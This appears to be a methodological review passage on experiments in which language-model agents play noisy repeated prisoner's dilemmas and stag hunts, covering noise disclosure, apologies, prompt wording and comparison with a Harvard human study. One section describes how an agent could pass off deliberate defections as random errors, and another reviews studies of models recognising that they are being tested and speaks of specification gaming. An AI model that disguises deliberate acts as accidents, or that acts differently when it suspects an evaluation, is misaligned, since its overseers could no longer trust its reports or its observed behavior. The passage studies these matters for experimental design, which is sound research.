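Confining noise to one player lets researchers test separately whether that player accepts punishment for its own errors and whether the other player is lenient. Flipping one player's moves with 10% probability produces as many errors on average as flipping both players' moves with 5% probability, and nearly the same chance of three rounds without an error (73% instead of 74%). But this design can't show what happens when both players make errors and each has to judge the other's.

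El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, tested something close to one-sided noise in one player. Four agents played a five-round stag hunt that succeeded only if all four chose stag. One was a program that always announced "stag" but chose hare either every time or half the time. The others did not know this. The table shows how often the other three chose stag.

| Program chooses hare | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 |
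|---|---|---|---|
| Every time | 98% | 43% | 38% |
| Half the time | 97% | 62% | 48% |

Groups without the program succeeded in 77% of rounds. If the program's own choices had caused all the additional failures, groups in which it chose hare half the time should have succeeded in at least 38%. They succeeded in 12%, so the other agents' reactions caused much of the loss. Liu and colleagues' stag hunt also applied noise to only certain agents, but it inverted all their moves. An agent that worked this out could have read each of those moves as its opposite, which is impossible with random flips.

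### What agents know about the noise

Agents can know about the noise in several degrees of detail, and each piece of information enables different behavior.

| Information | What an agent can do with it |
|---|---|
| None | Judge a defection only by the partner's earlier play |
| Errors occur | Excuse a defection, or pass off a deliberate one as an error |
| The noise rate | Compare the number of defections with the number of errors to expect |
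| Its own flips | Apologise, compensate its partner or accept punishment |
| Its partner's flips | Respond to what the partner intended, and detect false excuses |

In the human experiments at Harvard, players knew the error rate and which of their own moves had been flipped, but not which of their partner's had. Other combinations are possible, such as showing agents their own flips without giving the rate. Both agents should normally receive the same information, and know that they do, because an agent that apologises for an error will not be convincing if its partner doesn't know that errors occur.

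Merely telling an agent that errors are possible can change how it plays. Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that defected in the first of ten rounds and then always cooperated. GPT-4 normally never cooperated with this partner again. When the prompt mentioned that the other player could sometimes make mistakes, GPT-4 resumed cooperating in round 3. When the prompt instead described the partner's exact behavior, GPT-4 defected in every round, which earned it the most points. More information does not necessarily make an agent more forgiving. The game had no random noise and the prompt gave no error rate, so GPT-4 was responding to the idea of mistakes, not calculating how likely one was.

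An agent that knows when its own moves were flipped can apologise for the accident, but models differ in what prompts them to apologise. Ufeoshi and colleagues compared how often models apologised after exploiting a partner and after being exploited. When the prompt included an earlier round, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised more often after exploiting the partner, by 95 and 97 percentage points. The difference was only 14 points for Claude Opus 4.8, and Mistral Large 3 apologised 11 points more often after being exploited. An apology from Mistral would therefore be weak evidence of whose move had flipped.

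Repeated errors may also make a model less willing to apologise. After exploiting its partner, Claude apologised in about 70% of trials if both agents had apologised in the previous round, but in 23% if only Claude had. These apologies were also for deliberate defections, not accidents.

If agents know that errors occur but can't see which of their partner's moves were flipped, they can hide deliberate defections among the accidental ones. Suppose noise flips 5% of moves, and a player who otherwise cooperates deliberately defects in a random 5% of rounds. Its partner sees defections in 9.5% of rounds on average, compared with 5% for an honest player who always tries to cooperate. Over 100 rounds, a partner that became suspicious at ten defections would wrongly suspect the honest player about 3% of the time and miss the cheat about half the time. Over ten rounds, it could hardly tell the two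 players apart.

The log contains intended actions, so the experimenter can tell deliberate defections from those caused by noise. If agents deliberately defect after mutual cooperation more often when they know about the noise, they may be using it as cover, or they may expect less cooperation from their partner. Recording a private plan before each move, as Shi and colleagues did, can help distinguish these motives.

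### Hidden noise and suspicion

Experimenters might keep the noise secret because agents outside an experiment may encounter errors that nobody has warned them about. Hidden noise could test whether agents can infer from experience that errors occur.

However, the partner's moves alone can't provide that evidence, because random accidental defections look the same as deliberate ones at the same rate. An agent can be sure that the program is changing moves only if it can compare its own choices with the recorded moves. At 5% noise, at least one of an agent's own moves flips in 40% of ten-round games. If games are long and show agents both their intended and realised actions, hidden noise can therefore test whether agents infer the noise from experience. Otherwise, it mainly tests how charitable an agent is towards unexplained defections.

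An agent that does notice a changed move may conclude that the program has a bug or that someone is testing it. Its next choice may then depend on this suspicion as well as on its willingness to forgive. Recent studies suggest that such suspicion is possible but disagree about how often models express it and whether it matters:

- In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), language models playing assigned characters frequently remarked that someone was evaluating them. Their awareness grew during a single long conversation, and the character designed to be wary of exploitation was the most vocal. The researchers ran each test item only once per character and describe the results as illustrative.
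- In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), frontier models very rarely mentioned a possible test in their visible reasoning. The study treats this as a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it does.
- *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that models can often recognise tests and that this ability grows with model size. It also cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behavior changed little when they said that they were being tested.

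A repeated prisoner's dilemma probably looks like a test to a model even without noise. When Willis and colleagues disguised the game with a prose prompt, the models still appeared to recognise its structure and wrote strategies drawn from game theory. Constant suspicion would matter less for comparisons between conditions. But if hidden noise raised suspicion more than disclosed noise did, the experimenter could mistake the effect of suspicion for an effect of disclosure.

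To check for this, the experimenter can count the agents' remarks about tests and bugs in each condition, including games without noise. Agents may be suspicious without saying so, so it also helps to show copies of them the history of the finished game and ask how they think the program produced the moves.

### Omitting information and lying

Experimental economists generally do not lie to participants. People who expect lies may respond to what they think an experiment is really about instead of to the stated payoffs, and deception in one laboratory can make them distrust other laboratories. Psychologists more often accept deception if they explain it to participants afterwards. Economists usually treat leaving something out as less serious than stating something false, although an omission can still mislead.

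Akata and colleagues' experiment with human players shows how narrow the distinction can be. The researchers told 195 participants that they would play against either a human or an artificial agent, and later asked them to guess which. Every participant played against a language model. The statement was literally true, but it suggested a possibility that the design had ruled out. The researchers explained this to participants afterwards.

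Lying to models is a problem because false information changes which response is reasonable. If the prompt gives a noise rate of 1% but the program uses 10%, an agent that treats a defection as deliberate may be reasoning well from bad information. Distrust is a less immediate concern because a language model without memory can't carry it from one experiment to the next, although published prompts may enter the training data of later models.

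A designer can hide action flips from agents without lying if the wording is careful. After a flip from cooperation to defection, the designer can truthfully write "the move recorded for your partner was defection" but not "your partner chose to defect". The same applies to an agent's own moves. Altered messages can appear under the heading "message received", which does not attribute the exact words to the partner. Corrupted reports are harder to hide honestly because they are meant to misstate which move counted. To be honest, the designer has to call them signals and disclose that they can be wrong, as researchers do in monitoring experiments with people.

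### Changing only the disclosure

No published experiment appears to have varied what live language models know about action flips while keeping the flips the same. The closest is another part of the study by El Mir and colleagues, which limited whose messages each agent could see. The agents knew about these limits in only half the conditions. None of these groups contained the program that broke its promises. The table shows how often all four agents chose stag, based on 20 five-round games per condition.

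| Messages visible | Agents told what they could see | Agents not told |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 70% | 100% |
| Only those of two neighbours | 5% | 100% |
| Only the central agent's, except that the central agent saw all | 0% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that cooperation collapsed because agents reasoned about what they could not see, not because they lacked the messages. But the prompts with and without disclosure also differed in other ways. The prompt without disclosure left out the number of players and the past moves of players whose messages were hidden, while the one with disclosure added a question about whether it was safe to cooperate.

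Cooperation differed by 30 percentage points in the first row even though no messages were hidden, which shows how much these other differences may matter. Subtracting 30 from the 95-point difference in the second row leaves about 65 points that the disclosed limits might explain. This estimate is rough because cooperation without disclosure had already reached its maximum of 100%.

A cleaner test of action flips would use two prompts that differ in a single passage. Both could begin with this text, followed by the payoffs:

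> You and a partner will play several rounds. In each round, you both pick J or F at the same time. The program then records a move for each of you, and the recorded moves determine your points. After each round, you will both see the recorded moves.

The version without disclosure would continue:

> The program also saves each original pick in a file, separately for each player and round. You will not see this file.

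The version with disclosure would replace those two sentences with these:

> The program records the opposite of a pick with 5% probability, independently for each player and round. You will not see when this happens.

Every sentence in both versions is true, and the two are about equally long. The sentences about the file matter because extra text can change a model's play whatever its content. In both versions, the history should use the term "recorded moves" and leave out any earlier reasoning that reveals a flip. To test the effect of telling an agent about its own flips, the experimenter could add the agent's original pick to each line of the history.

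Researchers can also use the same games to test whether the new passage changes play before any error occurs. Until the first flip, agents in both conditions have played without errors, so any systematic difference in cooperation comes from the wording and the partner's response to it. At 5% noise, 36% of ten-round games never contain a flip, so researchers can make this comparison over whole games without telling agents anything false about noise. If disclosure works by helping agents excuse accidents, most of its effect should appear after a flip.

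When two models play each other, a small initial difference may grow, because one agent's extra defection can provoke the other to defect. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* proposes measuring this by comparing the effect of a prompt change between two models with its effect against fixed opponents. If telling agents about the noise had a larger effect between two models than against fixed opponents, that would suggest the models' reactions to each other had magnified it.

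## Matching a model experiment to a human one

A language model's result is comparable with a human result only if the model and the people played the same game with the same information. Many comparisons don't meet this condition. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) counts fifteen studies from 2022 to 2026 that compare models directly with people in strategic games. In one of them, Brookins and DeBacker found that GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and compared this with a human rate of 37% from earlier literature. When the human figure comes from another experiment, differences in wording, payoffs or feedback may explain part of the gap.

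The Harvard experiment is a good one to copy because Fudenberg and colleagues published the full instructions and the length of every game. The instructions are for the group with a benefit-cost ratio of 4 and a noise rate of 1/8, which had 90 participants.

### Copying one cell of the Harvard experiment

| Element | Harvard | Copy for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | A costs the player 2 units and gives the partner 8; B changes nothing | Same |
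| Continuation probability | 7/8 | Same, with the same game lengths |
| Noise | Flips each move with probability 1/8 | Same |
| Players | 90 people in groups of 24, 16, 30 and 20 | 90 agents in the same groups |
| Partners | A new one in every game | Same |
| No valid answer | Random move after 30 seconds | Random move after one failed retry |
| Earnings | $10, plus $1 for every 30 units | Units only |

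Each session ran half as many games as it had players, so the number of games determines the group size. The program rotates partners by splitting each group in half and shifting one half by one place after every game. The full replication takes about 8,700 decisions.

The rule for missing answers is easy to overlook. In the Harvard experiment, the computer chose at random for anyone who ran out of time, which happened in 0.55% of decisions. Recording a model's unreadable answers as defections would add noise biased toward defection, which the human players never faced. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* repeats the prompt until the answer is valid, which avoids this bias but hides how often the model failed to answer.

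Feedback has to match exactly. Harvard players could tell when noise had flipped their own move, so each line of the history needs the model's own pick as well as the two moves:

> Game 6, round 3. You picked A. Your move: B. The other player's move: A. You received 8 units.

A model that isn't shown the move it chose before noise was applied would know less than the human players did. Showing it the move its partner intended would give it more information than they had, and Rand and colleagues found that people cooperate more when they can see intentions.

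Most of the original instructions can stay, including the labels A and B, the worked example of the noise and the quiz. "Person" should become "player", since the partner is another model. The Harvard instructions explain how units turn into cash but never tell players to earn as much as possible, so the copy shouldn't either. Claude, for instance, always defected when Pal and colleagues told it to maximise its own points. *Modeling Human Behavior* gave its models that goal and also told them to be "a human decision-maker with limited ability to compute optimal strategies", which human participants don't need to be told.

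### What does not transfer

Paying players has no direct equivalent in a model experiment. Harvard players earned $22 on average, and a defection gained them 2 units, or about 7 cents. Promising a model dollars would be false, so the model version can only count units. Human leniency seems to have been a response to incentives, because when Fudenberg and colleagues also had participants divide money with a stranger, generosity there did not predict leniency in the game. A model that is equally lenient without payment may therefore be lenient for a different reason.

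People also learn from one game to the next. Across the Harvard groups with 1/8 noise, players opened with cooperation 72% of the time if their previous partner had done so, and 65% if not. A model can learn this way only if its prompt contains the earlier games, which would total 126 rounds by the end of the longest session. But longer histories lowered cooperation in several of the models described earlier, so a change over the session could come from the length of the prompt instead of from learning. A second version that starts every game with an empty history would show how much the earlier games matter, but not whether their effect comes from learning or from prompt length.

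In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 180 people play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas without noise against GPT-5.2, and another 54 play one another. They reset GPT-5.2 before each game, so only the people could carry experience from one game to the next. In the group that couldn't exchange messages, both players cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three games and 52% in the last three.

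A model's randomness is different from variation between people, but both can produce the same average cooperation rate. At Harvard, 76% of opening moves in the last four games were cooperative. Ninety copies of a model at temperature 0 should all open the first game with the same move, so their rate would be close to 0% or 100%. At a higher temperature the copies might also reach 76%, but each could be choosing at random, with a 76% chance of cooperating in each game. Only about a third of them would then open cooperatively in all four games (0.76⁴ = 33%), compared with 76% if that share of the copies always opened cooperatively and the rest never did.

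A control without injected noise shows how erratic the model is by itself. The Harvard estimates imply that people departed from their best-fitting strategy in about 5% of choices without noise and 9% with 1/8 noise. In the games without messages, Anwar and Georgalos estimated this rate at 16.5% for people and 3% for GPT-5.2. These rates depend on the list of candidate strategies, so they can be compared within each study but not between the two. Sending the model the same history many times helps separate random departures from deliberate ones, because its answers to an identical prompt differ only because of randomness.

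The published experiment may also be in the model's training data, since the instructions are online and Fudenberg and colleagues have deposited their data in a public archive. One check is to give a separate copy of the model the instructions and ask it to name the study and its results. Another is to disguise the game by multiplying every payoff by 3 and adding 10, which doesn't change which strategy earns the most. Mutual cooperation then yields 28 and mutual defection 10. If the model plays differently, the new numbers themselves may be the cause, so the change doesn't prove that its earlier play drew on the published study.

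The partners also differ. Harvard players met a mixed population in which an estimated 23% always defected, while a model in self-play meets only copies of itself. Anwar and Georgalos estimated the share of tit-for-tat in GPT-5.2's play at 90% without messages and 47% when the players could talk before each game. They attribute the difference to the histories its human partners produced, not to a change in the model. An experimenter can give a model more human-like partners by programming them to use the Harvard strategies in their estimated shares and to depart from them at the same 9% rate. Unlike the human players, these programs would not learn between games.

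A model can match the human cooperation rate in one cell by coincidence. In *Modeling Human Behavior*, Phi cooperated in 28% of rounds with a fixed partner and 50% with changing partners, averaging 39%. People averaged 42%, but they cooperated more with a fixed partner (56%) than with changing ones (28.5%). Phi's average was close to the human one even though changing partners had the opposite effect on its cooperation. A replication should therefore include at least two more Harvard cells, one without noise and one with a ratio of 1.5. Reproducing the 19-point fall in cooperation from noise and the 27-point fall from the lower ratio would be stronger evidence of human-like play than reproducing a single rate.

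### Estimating strategy shares in the same way

The estimate should use the original 11 strategies, the last four games and the intended actions. Running the code on the archived human data first should reproduce the published shares. For models, the shares describe runs rather than individuals, so "20% tit-for-two-tats" would mean about a fifth of the copies played that way in this experiment.

*Nicer Than Humans* uses a method with the same name, but it scores each game history from 0 to 1 for similarity to each strategy and averages the scores over histories. The scores need not add up to 1, so a score of 0.2 for a strategy does not mean that 20% of players used it.

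The Harvard method can tell cooperative strategies apart only after a defection, so Anwar and Georgalos counted the rounds that had an earlier defection in the same game. These made up 46.5% of rounds without messages but less than a sixth when people could talk to GPT-5.2. With noise at 1/8, about 56% of rounds in the last four Harvard games would have an earlier defection even if both players always tried to cooperate.

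Noise also makes both sides face defections. Without messages, GPT-5.2 punished defections for 2.4 rounds on average, while people across the treatments punished for between 0.5 and 1.5 rounds. But the person defected first in 99.6% of the no-message games where cooperation broke down, so people faced an unprovoked defection by GPT-5.2 in only about one game. Random flips would have tested both players' responses equally often.

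### When "forgiveness" means leniency

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) counts a defection as forgiven if the player cooperates in the next round. Affonso uses the word similarly when describing generous tit-for-tat as having 10% forgiveness after a defection. Under the Harvard definitions, both uses describe leniency, and forgiveness means returning to cooperation after retaliating.

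The difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose a programmed partner plays C, C, D, C, C, D, D, D, C, C. The table shows the scores for tit-for-tat and the lenient grim trigger, which defects forever after three bad rounds in a row.

| Measure | Tit-for-tat | Lenient grim trigger |
|---|---|---|
| "Forgiveness" in many model papers: cooperates right after any defection | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Leniency at Harvard | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
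| Forgiveness at Harvard | 2 of 4 | 0 of 1 |

By the definition common in model papers, the strategy that never returns to cooperation is the more forgiving one.

Comparisons with people can reverse in the same way. In the Harvard cell above, leniency was 66% and forgiveness 32%. Suppose a model cooperates after 45% of its partner's defections and a paper calls this its forgiveness rate. The model seems more forgiving than people when compared with the human forgiveness rate, but quicker to retaliate when compared with leniency, which is the closer equivalent. The result reverses in this way for any score between 32% and 66%. Even the comparison with leniency is only approximate if the 45% includes responses to repeated defections.

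### Comparisons that use other disturbances

At least two studies have put people and models through the same disruption, but neither disruption was random noise in the players' moves.

In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025) compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents, each with and without communication. The groups played a game in which players harvest apples that grow back only if some are left on the tree. Every episode included a program that harvested unsustainably. The researchers also removed apples one to three times per episode, taking each apple with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 but sparing the last one on a tree. This gave nine scenarios for each of the four groups. People with communication were the most resilient. Communication also helped the GPT-4 agents, but they remained below the human level.

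Neither disturbance tests how players judge an accidental defection. The harvesting program is designed to behave selfishly in every episode, and the removals change the supply of apples without changing anyone's move. All groups also faced the scenarios in the same order, from mildest to harshest. People's steady scores could therefore reflect practice as well as resilience, although the GPT-4 agents also carried memories forward.

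The scoring also mixes recovery with ordinary performance. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues divided each group's results by a baseline shared by all four groups, built from five episodes per group. Suppose one group normally keeps 50 apples and another 30, the shared baseline is 40, and both lose a fifth of their apples. The first group scores 40/40, or 1.0, and the second 24/40, or 0.6, although they were equally resistant to the shock. People did leave more apples on the trees than the GPT-4 agents, which tended to take the last ones. Also scoring each group against its own undisturbed play would separate recovery from ordinary performance.

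Singh and colleagues had ten people and the best-performing model from an earlier tournament each play two prisoner's dilemma games, one against an opponent that switched strategy partway through and one against an opponent with a fixed strategy.

| Player and opponent | Rounds to recover | Cooperation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, fixed opponent | 3.2 | 78.5% | 4.12 |
| People, switching opponent | 5.4 | 62.3% | 3.76 |
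| Model, fixed opponent | 2.1 | 81.4% | 4.25 |
| Model, switching opponent | 3.7 | 66.8% | 4.01 |

The table shows that the model recovered faster from the switch than people did and cooperated more afterwards. Singh and colleagues contradict the table in their introduction, where they write that models adapted more slowly than people, and in their conclusion, where they write that people cooperated more in the long term.

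The table gives recovery times even against fixed opponents, where there was no switch to recover from. Subtracting those times reduces the model's lead from 1.7 rounds to 0.6. The reported payoff of 4.25 also can't be the average points per round over the same rounds as the reported 81.4% cooperation rate, because a player who cooperates that often can average at most 3.37 points at the payoffs the study used. With only ten people, the experiment is too small to support a firm conclusion about who adapts faster.

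Even a reliable version of the switching experiment would not measure recovery from noise. A good player changes its strategy when its opponent switches to a new one, but after a random flip it is often better to carry on, because the opponent's strategy has not changed. A player that reacts to the first sign of change would do well in the switching experiment but could do badly with noise.

### How much the prompt alone can change

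A difference between people and a model may also depend on details of the prompt that have no human counterpart. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* measured the effect of such details in ten-round games between two copies of the same model, with 30 games per condition. The researchers varied the format of the persona (a short description of the agent's character), the wording of the game and the format of the history. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points. Asterisks mark differences that were not statistically significant.

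| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona format | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Wording of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
| History format | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds when the persona was written in plain prose and in 23.0% when it was written as bullet points. That 75-point gap is about four times the effect that a noise level of 1/8 had on people at Harvard. Changing the wording of the game affected GPT-5.2's cooperation about as much as the noise affected people's.

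Formatting may not explain the whole gap. The prose version mentioned "staying competitive" at the end of a sentence, while the list had a separate instruction to be "strategic and competitive", which may have given competition more weight. Interaction between the two copies also enlarged the effect, since the same change of persona shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by only 27 points on average against four fixed opponents.

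*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same team, found that replacing the prose persona with bullet points changed DeepSeek's cooperation by only about 1 point. Testing a prompt on one model is therefore weak evidence of whether another model is sensitive to it. The human participants at Harvard had no assigned persona, so a replication can avoid the largest source of variation by leaving the persona out. It still has to present the history in some format, and the 13.8-point difference for Gemini is too uncertain to rule out a sizeable effect.

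The apparent effect of noise also depends on how often the model cooperates without it. If GPT-5.2 kept choosing the same moves, randomly flipping 1/8 of them would lower its realised cooperation from 98% to 86% with the prose persona and raise it from 23% to 30% with the bullet points. An experimenter should therefore run both the noisy games and the noise-free control with each version of the prompt, and compare the effect of noise between versions. Ye and colleagues recommend deciding before the experiment which changes to test and what result would preserve the claim. For the claim that a model is more lenient than people, the criterion could be that its leniency stays above the human rate in every format.

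### What a paper should report

For others to compare its results with those from people or other models, a paper needs to give at least the following:

- the payoffs, the continuation probability, the actual game lengths and what players knew about the end of the game
- what the noise altered, its rate and direction, whose moves or messages it affected, and whether the draws were independent
- the complete prompts, with a sample history that shows how a flipped move appears to each player
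- the exact model version, temperature and reasoning settings, and whether agents remembered earlier games
- who the partners were, and how the program handled unreadable answers and how often they occurred
- the number of independent runs, games and decisions
- intended and realised cooperation, in the first round and overall, with and without noise
- leniency and forgiveness by the Harvard definitions, with the number of cases behind each rate
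- the candidate strategies behind any estimated shares, and the estimated rate of departures from them
- the results with at least one other prompt format, and which other choices remain untested

Publishing the log of intended, realised and reported actions for every round would also let other researchers recalculate these measures with their own definitions.
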